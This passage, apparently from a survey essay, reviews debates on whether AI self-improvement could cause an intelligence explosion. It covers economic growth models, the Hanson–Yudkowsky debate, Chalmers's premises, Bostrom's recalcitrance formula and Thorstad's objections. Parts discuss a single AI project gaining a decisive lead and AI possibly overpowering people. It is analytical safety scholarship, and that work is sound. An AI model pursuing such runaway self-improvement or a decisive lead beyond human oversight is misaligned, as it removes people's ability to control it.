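The farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times as fast as the farming economy. If another mode of growth brought a similar jump, output would double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson's dates for the next transition range from 1976, which had already passed, to 2120, depending on the method. He suggested that computers might cause it by replacing most human labour, but the data contain nothing about AI.

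Hanson's model fits the record with an average error of 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. Hanson's model also has more adjustable parameters, which makes a good fit easier. The forecast is less secure than the fit because it extrapolates from two economic transitions and an earlier period of growth in animal brains. Another version of the model, which adds up four exponentials, gives a next doubling time of about 18 days to four years. In a June 1998 post, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson had given a range of one month to four years.

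Hanson tested the models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The four-exponential version predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-mode version, which Hanson preferred, predicted only 22-fold. The three-mode version also implies that output would be doubling every 12 or 13 years around 2020, halfway through a slow transition to the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, but the latest doubling took about 19 years.

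### Roodman's test

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, returned to the smooth curve and added chance to it, so that wars, plagues and lucky inventions could alter all later growth. He fitted this model to world output since 10,000 BC and found that the percentage growth rate rose in proportion to output raised to a power of about 0.55, equivalent to p = 1.55. When he simulated growth from 2019 onward, output reached infinity by 2047 in half the runs, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way.

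Roodman did not believe this forecast, and his own tests gave evidence against the model. He fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years many times. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. When he repeated the test for later dates, output in 1870 and 1913 was also unexpectedly high, while growth since 1990 was slower and steadier than the model predicted. If the model were right, its errors would be scattered at random. The run of high values suggests that the industrial revolution was a real break with the past, as in Hanson's account.

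The data may not be good enough to settle the matter, because nobody measured world output in 5000 BC. Hanson took most of his figures from the economist Brad DeLong, who had derived the early ones from population estimates. Roodman multiplied early population by a subsistence income of $400 a year. Kremer, Hanson and Roodman therefore rely on much the same guesses about ancient population, so their results are not independent evidence.

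Ben Garfinkel raised this problem in *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (2020) and cited radiocarbon evidence that farming brought separate bursts of growth in different regions. In the discussion that followed, Roodman agreed that acceleration may well have come in episodes, and that all of them might be over. But he pointed out that episodes do not rule out an explosion. If one transition brought doubling times of days or weeks, the next might follow within days and bring doubling times of seconds.

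Economic growth accelerated over the long run, but income per person in the richest economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributes this to a change in family size. For most of the last 10,000 years, extra output supported more people, who produced more ideas. Once richer families stopped having more children, extra output no longer increased the number of inventors in the same way.

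AI could restore that link, because companies can spend their income on more machine researchers. Solomonoff's first equation describes this loop. The historical record makes such a loop more plausible, but past growth rates are a poor guide to how fast it would run with AI, since people take decades to raise and train and a copy of a program does not.

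## Yudkowsky, Hanson and the evidence from human evolution, 2008–2013

All the growth in the economic record came from people with much the same brains. In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated whether that record is any guide to minds that can improve themselves. Their posts, on a blog they shared, later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was slang for an AI improving itself very quickly.

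Yudkowsky and Hanson both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and have an almost unprecedented impact. They disagreed most about the chance that a single program would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 percent and judged that Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. Yudkowsky also expected programmers to write an AI directly, while Hanson thought emulations, which are detailed computer copies of particular human brains, would come first. Today's leading systems fit neither description, since most of their abilities come from training.

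### Closing the loop

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the idea of an optimisation process, which is anything that finds rare good designs among a huge number of possible ones. Car parts assembled at random would almost never make something that could travel. Natural selection and human thought can both produce designs as improbable as a working car.

Natural selection works very slowly compared with a programmer, who can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) gives the standard formulas for how a mutation spreads. A mutation that gives its carriers a reproductive advantage of s in a population of N has a chance of about 2s of spreading to everyone, and if it does, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. With an advantage of 3 percent and a population of 100,000, the chance is 6 percent and the time is 768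 generations, or about 20,000 years for humans.

The products of evolution also rarely improve evolution itself. A cat is far more complicated than the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection that produced it, but better cats don't make the cycle work better. Yudkowsky named a few exceptions, such as sexual reproduction, which combines useful mutations from different parents.

Culture changes much faster than the brain, which has hardly changed since the invention of farming. People can learn from science to think more carefully, but nobody has been able to rebuild a brain.

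An AI that could rewrite its own design would remove this limit, because anything it learned about designing minds would improve its own mind. Yudkowsky compared this to folding a graph in on itself. A labourer who pushes a wheelbarrow at constant speed covers the same distance every minute. If the labourer's speed were proportional to the distance already covered, the distance would grow exponentially.

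Exponential growth like the wheelbarrow's falls short of an explosion. Suppose that a mind's ability A depends on the total effort E spent on improving it, so that A = E^r, where r is the returns to research effort. If the AI supplies all the effort, at a rate equal to its ability, then dE/dt = A, and

dA/dt = rA^(2 − 1/r)

The growth exponent p is therefore 2 − 1/r. With r = 1, as for the wheelbarrow, p is 1 and growth is exponential. With r = 2, p is 1.5 and growth is hyperbolic. With r = 1/2, p is 0, so ability rises by the same amount every year even though the AI is improving itself.

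### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky made the size of these returns the central question. He called them returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much a mind gains by using its thinking to get a larger brain, a faster brain or a better design. Like Turing, he compared the process to a nuclear reactor. In the first reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more and the reaction doubled every two minutes, whereas with an average of 0.9994 it would have died away.

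The delay between rounds also matters. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons appear late, and the Chicago reaction could not have sustained itself without them. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced a multiplication factor of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to exhaust fast forms of reinvestment, such as rewriting code or renting more computers, before it built any chip factories.

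The evidence about returns is mixed. Giving a fixed chess program exponentially more computing power raises its rating only linearly, which suggests steeply diminishing returns. But better programs made a large difference. Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion in 1997, and used about a fifth of the computing power. Yudkowsky concluded that no single growth law covers all such cases. He gave particular weight to human evolution because it improved minds themselves.

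### The argument from hominid brains

Yudkowsky uses "hominids" to mean humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, with about six times as much prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning. The overall layout is much the same, but human abilities have changed enormously in only a few hundred thousand generations since the split.

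Yudkowsky argues that the timing of human evolution is evidence against steeply diminishing returns. By his dates, *Australopithecus*, an early ape-like hominid, preceded *Homo erectus* by 3.2 million years, and *Homo erectus* preceded *Homo sapiens* by 1.8 million. If each advance had needed ten times as much selection as the last, the second interval should have been much longer than the first, but it was shorter.

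He also considers the brain's energy use, about 20 percent of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19 percent. If extra thinking were of little use, brains would shrink and leave the energy for other organs. Hominid brains grew instead, so better designs must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, for example, people may spend more on it in total.

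The formulas for mutations also imply that a mutation with a tiny advantage usually disappears, so hominid brains could not have kept evolving if each change had brought almost no benefit.

Yudkowsky inferred that even a blind process could keep producing better minds without ever-greater effort. Engineers should find it easier because they can plan. Evolution, for example, has produced freely rotating wheels only a handful of times, because it cannot plan past intermediate forms that do not work. If an AI's own growing ability replaced the steady pressure of natural selection, its progress should speed up. Self-improvement might also start well below the level of Good's ultraintelligent machine, because natural selection produced human intelligence without being intelligent itself.

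The hominid record would have to be quite precise to support an explosion. If equal amounts of selection always bring equal gains in ability, r is 1 and growth is exponential, which could still be very fast. Yudkowsky thought the record looked linear or somewhat better than linear, but the growth rate would rise only if it were better than linear.

Evolution is also an uncertain guide to engineering. Yudkowsky said he would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build the equivalent of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*, because most of the brain's machinery is already in a chimpanzee. But he accepted that it could take that long. Evolution tested its changes in whole animals over whole lifetimes, and AI developers may have no easy way to do the same.

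### Hanson's case for small innovations

Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team understood the key ideas years before almost anyone else and used its own tools to improve those tools, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's work was a poor comparison, because a mouse does not improve the brain of the person using it.

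Hanson also tested Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the optimisation process matter most, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with them. Hanson listed five dramatic events in the early fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago, and thought perhaps two of them fitted. In the human record, writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming but did little to help farmers. Yudkowsky replied that one innovation can lead to another of a different kind. Farming, for example, produced surpluses, which supported cities, where people invented writing. This history is plausible, but it leaves the theory with few clear predictions about when growth should speed up.

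Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the value of more minds. Hanson expected the future economy to grow by copying emulated workers, whereas Yudkowsky expected better-designed minds to matter much more than additional ones. Yudkowsky cited a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat an internet team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. But he later noted that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's online discussions, which makes the game much weaker evidence.

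Culture is a bigger problem for the hominid argument, because much of the human advantage over chimpanzees may come from the number of people and their ability to build on one another's knowledge. Yudkowsky set out this objection himself in 2013. If humans gained most of their advantage by crossing a threshold into cumulative culture, they cannot cross it again, and better brains might bring much smaller gains.

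Suppose a society's success depends on the largest amount of thinking its members can combine. If 100 million people share nothing, that amount is one person's thinking. If they share 1 percent, it equals the thinking of a million people. Sharing everything would multiply it by only another 100.

Yudkowsky replied that individual brains must matter too, because chimpanzees would probably never understand algebra even if they could share their thoughts perfectly. He also doubted that a species as young as humans had already crossed every important threshold, since AI systems could copy whole skills, which people can't do. These arguments make further large gains plausible, but the hominid record doesn't show how large they would be.

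### One project or the whole economy

Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed that chimpanzees fell behind because they could not acquire the genes that produced hominid improvements. Hanson thought this barrier was exceptional. People can copy one another's ideas, so the first farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads. He expected the leading brain emulation project to be at most about a year ahead of its rivals, and he expected most later gains to come from many small improvements.

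Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI might bring the barrier back. An improvement to one AI's design might not work in another, and nobody could install it in a human brain. The conditions that Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed include the following:

| | Favours one project | Favours growth across the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Source of progress | a few large insights | many small innovations |
| AI designs | too different to share improvements | similar enough to share them |
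| Research results | secret | published, copied or sold |
| Leading projects | few | many |

Whether a lead matters also depends on the speed of growth. Suppose one project is seven days ahead and none of its methods leak. If AI capability doubles once a year, the project is about 1 percent ahead of its nearest rival. If it doubles every day, the project is 128 times as capable.

Hanson's argument therefore depends on leaks. If the next of his growth modes doubled output every month, a leader that stayed a year ahead would produce about 4,000 times as much as its rivals. To avoid falling that far behind, rivals would have to catch up before growth became that fast, or copy or buy the leader's improvements.

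Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts, argued that an emulation project might be able to keep its secrets. It could make millions of copies of a few loyal experts and use the copies, which would start with the same aims, to improve the technology further. Hanson doubted that the copies would stay loyal, since even twins fight.

By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved some way towards Hanson on this point. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared methods, and Hanson had argued that successful AI designs would become more alike. Yudkowsky still expected one project to pull ahead, mainly because he thought the returns on reinvestment would be very large.

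### Problems with the hominid record

In 2008 Yudkowsky treated natural selection on hominids as a roughly constant pressure. In 2013 he wrote that selection for intelligence had almost certainly increased, because competition between humans depends more on brains than competition between most animals does. Stronger selection could therefore explain the apparent acceleration in brain growth without any increase in the returns.

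Sexual selection could hide diminishing returns. If everyone wants the cleverest available partner, a tiny advantage in intelligence can bring many more children, and the mutation behind it will spread even though it adds little ability. Yudkowsky accepted this but thought only a strained reading of the evidence could support the conclusion that returns had fallen sharply. His argument from mutations limits how far the reproductive benefits of intelligence can have fallen, but it is much less informative about gains in ability.

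Fossils preserve the size of a brain but not what it could do. Humans have about four times the ability of chimpanzees if ability is measured by brain volume, and vastly more if it is measured by technology, though much of that larger gap comes from culture. The same history can therefore give a value of r above or below 1, depending on the measure. Yudkowsky admitted that he was relying on general impressions of evidence such as throat shapes, tools and campfires, which "just sort of look linear".

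All this evidence also comes from one lineage, which people study because it succeeded. Chimpanzees have been evolving for as long since their split from the human line and show no comparable change. Yudkowsky suggested that hominids went through a lucky cascade, in which a better understanding of other minds led to language, then politics, then sexual selection for wit. If so, their history shows that natural selection can produce large gains, but not that a randomly chosen mind would have a similar path available.

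A related problem is that people can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if it almost never does. Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed this effect in 2012, and Yudkowsky explains it with an example about lockpickers. Each has five hours to open five locks, and every lock takes more than five hours on average. Nearly all fail. Those who succeed will tend to have opened the locks at fairly even intervals, whether a lock takes ten hours on average or a hundred. The time a very unlikely step took on Earth is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty.

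This weakens the hominid argument less than it might seem. Suppose evolution went through five such steps in four billion years. The chance that a particular step took less than five million years is about 0.6 percent, so the path from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* was probably not one of them. The chance that it took less than 50 million years, roughly the time since our mouse-like ancestors, is about 6 percent. The earlier evolution of a mouse-like brain may still have been extraordinarily unlikely. These conclusions depend on disputed assumptions about how to reason from one's own existence.

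### Concessions and shared tests

Hanson thought there was a 25–50% chance that his sequence of growth modes would not continue roughly as before. He accepted that improvements to the process of innovation may be larger than average. After reading a draft of the 2013 paper, he added that he had left better brains out of his growth model to keep it manageable, not because he thought their effects were negligible.

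Yudkowsky conceded that his historical comparisons were "at best good for qualitative predictions". He could argue that progress should speed up, but he couldn't say by how much. Hanson thought economists' concepts were more reliable because thousands of researchers had tested them on other cases. Yudkowsky answered that those cases all involved human brains, so the concepts might fail once the brains changed.

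Yudkowsky and Hanson came closest to a shared test on whether one project could pull far ahead. Hanson listed conditions that affect how much the best competitor outperforms the rest, such as the number of competitors, the speed of leaks and the importance of a few crucial design choices. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added how quickly a competitor's output improves that competitor.

Yudkowsky and Hanson did not agree on how to measure the returns on better minds. In 2013 Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its growth curves and say which past observations would rule them out, though he expected this to give only a few crude answers. During the debate, Hanson had already pointed him to endogenous growth theory, a field in which economists model where innovations come from.

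## The argument in philosophy, 2010–2025

Good did not say how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated Good's argument as a list of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers distinguishes three levels. AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is about as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. With Chalmers's cautious time limits filled in, the argument runs:

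1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. Conclusion: AI++ will exist within a few centuries.

Each step holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Nuclear war, a legal ban and lack of interest all count. An inability to design anything better does not count, because it would make one of the premises false. Without this restriction, the conclusion would be only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

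Chalmers gives two reasons for premise 1. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate a brain. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. The second argument fails if evolution needed enormous luck. In 2010 Chalmers thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

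Premise 2 depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction does not qualify, because getting better at it does not give parents more intelligent children. Brain emulation does not qualify either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably qualifies, because developers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. Even with an extendible method, the premise would be false if human intelligence were the limit of what people can create, but Chalmers sees little reason to expect that.

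### The proportionality thesis

Premise 3 contains Good's argument. Chalmers supports it with the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first AI+ is 10 percent more intelligent than its creator, it can design a successor at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and the successor can do the same.

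Suppose AI++ requires 100 times human intelligence, a figure Chalmers uses as an example. Gains of 10 percent per generation would reach it in 49 generations. If the gains halved each time, to 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on, the total improvement would never exceed about 21 percent.

The thesis therefore sets a minimum size for each step, which Good's premises did not, but it doesn't limit how long each step takes. If the first of the 49 generations takes a year and each later one takes a third longer than the last, the whole series takes about four million years. Chalmers addresses the timing by separately assuming that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain. Faster hardware helps only if slow thinking is delaying the next design.

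Chalmers's argument requires the thesis to hold only for one type of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. The process could also start below human level, if a less intelligent system were able to improve itself.

His main evidence is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He writes that their design abilities differed relatively little, but Turing's work led to the computer and the average person's led to nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) objects that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it is little evidence of what would happen in the fortieth round of self-improvement. Thorstad also argues that the comparison confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have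 been more intelligent than Turing and still unable to design a computer.

*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that includes the use of tools. Turing, for example, drew on the mathematics and engineering of earlier generations. If most design ability is techne, a cleverer individual may be only slightly better at designing minds, although an AI could inherit human tools and add to them.

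The AI researcher Toby Walsh also argues that being good at a task differs from being able to improve one's ability at it. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) cites Chalmers's chain of generations in reply, but the chain assumes the proportionality thesis, which is what Walsh disputes. Chalmers himself thought the thesis was the most promising place to attack his argument. When he replied to 26 commentaries in 2012, he expressed mild disappointment that none had focused on it.

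### An explosion without "intelligence"

The argument also seems to need a single quantity called intelligence. In an article published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had given a talk on the subject without defining AI, AI+ or AI++. In his 2010 paper, Chalmers defines them by comparison with people and mice, then gives a version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence".

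This version needs two abilities, G and H. G, which might be programming, is self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more of it can create a system with proportionately more still. H is an ability people care about, such as the ability to do science, and a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H. If people can create a system with more G than they have, G explodes and H rises with it.

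An explosion in programming ability might leave other abilities far behind. Chalmers leaves open how strongly other abilities are connected to programming, but he notes that an indirect connection is enough for them to increase too. For instance, better programmers need not be happier, but they might be better at creating happy systems.

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into three kinds. Structural obstacles prevent any ability from amplifying itself, correlation obstacles prevent the explosion from spreading to other abilities, and manifestation obstacles are the defeaters. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he thinks the most likely reason for the explosion to fail is that people or machines choose not to continue it. Cadets and staff at the West Point military academy told him that the US government probably would not try to stop such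 research, because a foreign power might then succeed first.

### Speed and intelligence

Chalmers does not consider a mind more intelligent if it only thinks the same thoughts faster. So a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could happen separately, although they would reinforce each other. If each doubling of speed in Solomonoff's four-year series also increased intelligence by 10 percent, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within the four years.

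The AI theorist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asked what a society of software minds in a simulated world would notice if the minds and their surroundings all started running 1,000 times as fast. Nothing inside the simulation would seem different to them, because their clocks would speed up along with their thoughts. If they could see out, the rest of the universe would appear to have slowed down 1,000-fold. If their speed rose hyperbolically, an endless future for them would fit into a finite time outside, and the outside world would appear to slow towards a complete stop.

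People outside the society would see 1,000 years of its history go by every year. They could record events and replay them in slow motion, falling further and further behind, until the society became too fast to record. Its messages might also become unintelligible, because perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. Hutter doubts that outsiders would still connect what they saw with intelligence. The inhabitants would experience ordinary history, so perhaps nobody would observe an intelligence explosion.

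An AI that improves AI is not sealed off in this way. Hutter also considers speeding up a mind without its surroundings, which gives it more time to think about each observation. A researcher running 1,000 times as fast would experience the two years it takes to build a large data centre as 2,000 years. More thought should lead to better decisions, but there may be a limit to what anyone can do with the same information.

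Extra computing power could instead support more inhabitants. No individual would become more intelligent, but the society could produce more inventions per calendar year. Adding inhabitants, or only speeding them up, could still greatly accelerate AI progress, as long as the work did not have to wait for something slow outside the society.

Hutter also asks whether intelligence has a maximum. Perfect play is the limit of skill in noughts and crosses, and in chess too, though no practical computer could calculate it for chess. Hutter and Shane Legg had earlier proposed a general measure of intelligence based on how well a system achieves its goals across all computable environments. The measure runs from 0 to 1, so intelligence measured this way cannot grow without limit.

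A change of scale can make the limit disappear. Suppose a chess program's ability I rises steadily from 0 towards perfect play at 1. If ability is measured by 1/(1 − I) instead, the score goes to infinity as the program approaches perfection, although its moves are the same. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible in this case. He also doubts that humans are close to the maximum, but considers it unclear whether there is enough room above them for an explosion.

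### Bostrom's formula

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom put the question in terms of effort and difficulty:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Suppose the AI does all the work and its effort is proportional to its intelligence I. If recalcitrance is a constant R, then

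dI/dt = aI/R

where a is the effort per unit of intelligence. This is exponential growth, which can be slow. As Thorstad points out, intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold.

If recalcitrance instead falls as b/I, so that it halves whenever intelligence doubles, then

dI/dt = aI²/b

which is the p = 2 curve and reaches infinity at a finite date. More generally, if recalcitrance varies as I^q, the growth exponent p is 1 − q. Any steady power-law fall, however gentle, makes p greater than 1 and produces a singularity in the equation.

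Human researchers would also contribute at first. In the table below, the AI and the researchers contribute equally to begin with. The researchers' effort then stays constant, while the AI's grows with its intelligence. Growth starts at about 8 percent a month in all three columns.

| Months | Recalcitrance doubles when intelligence doubles | Recalcitrance is constant | Recalcitrance halves when intelligence doubles |
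|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 17 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 25 |
| 18 | 2.1 | 3 | infinite |

The last column matches the figures that Thorstad reports from Bostrom's model, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Intelligence passes 1,000 only about 19 hours before it becomes infinite. Ord objects that this could happen only if the time for a full round of improvement shrank towards zero.

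### Can anyone measure recalcitrance?

Bostrom's formula cannot be wrong if it is used only after the fact, because recalcitrance is effort divided by progress. If progress slows while effort stays the same, recalcitrance must have risen. To make a prediction with it, someone has to measure effort and intelligence over one period, work out how recalcitrance changes as intelligence rises, and test the result on a later period.

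Whether recalcitrance is falling depends on the unit of intelligence. If constant effort doubles a program's score every year, each additional point takes less effort than the last, so recalcitrance measured per point is falling. If the unit is one doubling, recalcitrance is constant. Researchers therefore need to choose a unit first, and they need some reason to think that the AI's contribution to research depends on intelligence measured in that unit.

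Bostrom used Moore's law to support the claim that recalcitrance would fall. He asked readers to suppose that roughly constant effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, which he described as broadly in line with past progress in hardware and software. Thorstad replied that the effort was not constant, since semiconductor research grew about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. He added that doubling the number of transistors is not the same as doubling intelligence. He concluded that hardware's recalcitrance was rising.

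That conclusion holds for percentage gains but not for Bostrom's definition, which measures effort per unit gained. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold over the period, and so did the number added each year. Research effort rose only 18-fold, so each extra transistor took about 165,000 times less research. Thorstad's criticism therefore depends on his second point, that intelligence grows much more slowly than the number of transistors.

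Bostrom had other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. An AI could move to more or better computers, or read the whole Library of Congress. If brain emulation came first, its developers could quickly simplify the early versions. Thorstad finds these gains plausible, but sees no reason to think they would continue to superintelligence. For example, he argues that humanity already has the knowledge in the Library of Congress, and it "has only taken us so far". *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a post for an online reading group on the book, likewise describes hardware and content gains as one-off gains that developers have probably already used up. If so, the argument for a fast takeoff depends on a huge increase in effort, most of it from the AI itself.

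### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad is willing to assume that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. He rejects the claim that growth in machine intelligence would then accelerate until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish go first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Replacing the researchers with AI would not help, because the decline comes from the problems, not the researchers. Even a small loss of productivity would become large over many rounds of self-improvement.

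Defenders can accept all of this and still expect acceleration, because the research workforce also grows with each round. As with Solomonoff's doublings, progress slows only if the required research grows faster than the workforce. Thorstad notes that many models of an intelligence explosion include diminishing productivity and treats this as a concession. But those models can still produce an explosion, so the objection depends on how much productivity falls.

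Bottlenecks are a separate problem, because one slow step can delay a whole process. If nine-tenths of the work can be done arbitrarily fast but the rest cannot be sped up, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Thorstad later writes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an explosion, but his example shows only that a bottleneck would limit its speed. Tenfold progress would still bring a decade of advances in a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a similar speedup, in which AI compresses decades of scientific and technological development into years or months.

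Thorstad's argument from physical limits also starts with computer chips. Denser circuits need more power and produce more heat, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms wide. Engineers may find ways around such limits, but he expects growth to slow while they look. Chalmers and Hutter accept that physics prevents infinite growth. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the maximum possible intelligence, and Hutter argues that computers are still very far from the physical limits of computation. These replies support the view that the limit is high, but do not show that AI would approach it quickly. Better software could bring gains without smaller transistors, though Thorstad suspects that some algorithms are already close to the best possible.

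Faster hardware may also add little intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. If intelligence follows the same pattern, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow much faster than exponentially.

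The choice of scale also matters. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. A linear rise in rating is thus an exponential rise in the odds of winning. A straight line on a chess chart is therefore weak evidence against exponential growth in intelligence, though this does not show that exponential growth is the right description. Thorstad invites his opponents to propose a better measure. One candidate is the amount of research AI can do, which can grow through faster systems and more copies even if no single system becomes much more intelligent.

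Thorstad's remaining objection is about the burden of proof. He thinks sustained, accelerating growth over many orders of magnitude is so unusual that we should initially consider it improbable, and that Chalmers and Bostrom offer too little evidence to make it much more probable. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that growth will continue until machines are as far beyond people in intelligence as people are beyond mice. It is less persuasive against a shorter acceleration, since Hanson estimates that the world economy's growth rate rose at least 60-fold when farming gave way to industry.

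### A weaker hypothesis

In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) base their defence partly on that difference. They separate a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version has much better support and would be nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk on the same dispute, similarly treats the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could, within a short time, change AI enough to affect safety.

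This limits the implications of Thorstad's argument but doesn't refute it, because he was arguing against the strong version. He had already warned that a slower or smaller explosion would give people more time to react and make it harder to show that AI could overpower them. Anyone who adopts the weak hypothesis still has to answer that point.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson argue for the strong version using evidence from machine learning and a new mathematical model. In the model, the number of AI researchers is by default proportional to effective compute. In an online discussion of the draft, a critic objected that identical AI systems would not contribute as much as different people, and that accuracy on a task tends to rise linearly as computing power rises exponentially.

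Kirk-Giannini replied that copies would work on many tasks in parallel, not on improving a single answer. He imagined duplicating Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. The copies would start with the same ideas but could retrain and develop new ones. A laboratory that hired more people, by contrast, would eventually have to accept weaker candidates. The critic agreed that a few copies might raise output almost in proportion to their number, but expected a company full of copies to share all of Ava's blind spots.

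The reply answers Thorstad's point about hardware only if AI systems are as adaptable as Ava. His point about ideas depends on the returns to research effort, which Kirk-Giannini and Davidson try to estimate from data. The online discussion also revealed errors in the draft's figures, and Kirk-Giannini agreed that two needed correcting. One was the lower end of the 90 percent range for an estimate of r, which should have been 0.82 instead of 0.082. The corrected range, 0.82 to 2.42, includes values at which progress would slow down and values at which it would accelerate.

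## Growth economics and models of AI takeoff, 1995–2024

The concept of returns to research effort comes from growth economics, the field Hanson recommended to Yudkowsky in 2008. Many recent models of an intelligence explosion start from an equation the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995.

### The Jones equation

In several growth models of the early 1990s, a larger research workforce meant permanently faster growth. If a country doubled its number of researchers, the percentage growth rate of its technology would double too. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicts this. Their research workforces had grown several-fold since the 1950s, but their economies were not growing faster. Jones proposed a modified model, with this equation for the growth of ideas:

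dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

- A is the level of technology, or the stock of useful ideas.
- L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each of them is.
- λ describes duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 1/2, it takes four times as many, because people who work at the same time repeat some of each other's work and have to coordinate.
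- β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. The higher it is, the more work each further percentage gain in technology takes.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δL^λ/A^β. With a fixed number of researchers, the top of this fraction stays the same while the bottom rises with every new idea, so growth slows. Suppose β is 1 and technology starts growing at 5 percent a year. It doubles in 20 years, but the next doubling takes 40 years and the third takes 80. Ord notes that a constant population rules out even exponential growth.

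Steady growth therefore requires a growing number of researchers. If that number rises by n percent a year, the growth rate of technology settles at λn/β percent, which is why Jones concluded that long-run growth depends on population growth. If the researchers are programs, better technology can increase their number, and growth becomes hyperbolic when λ is greater than β.

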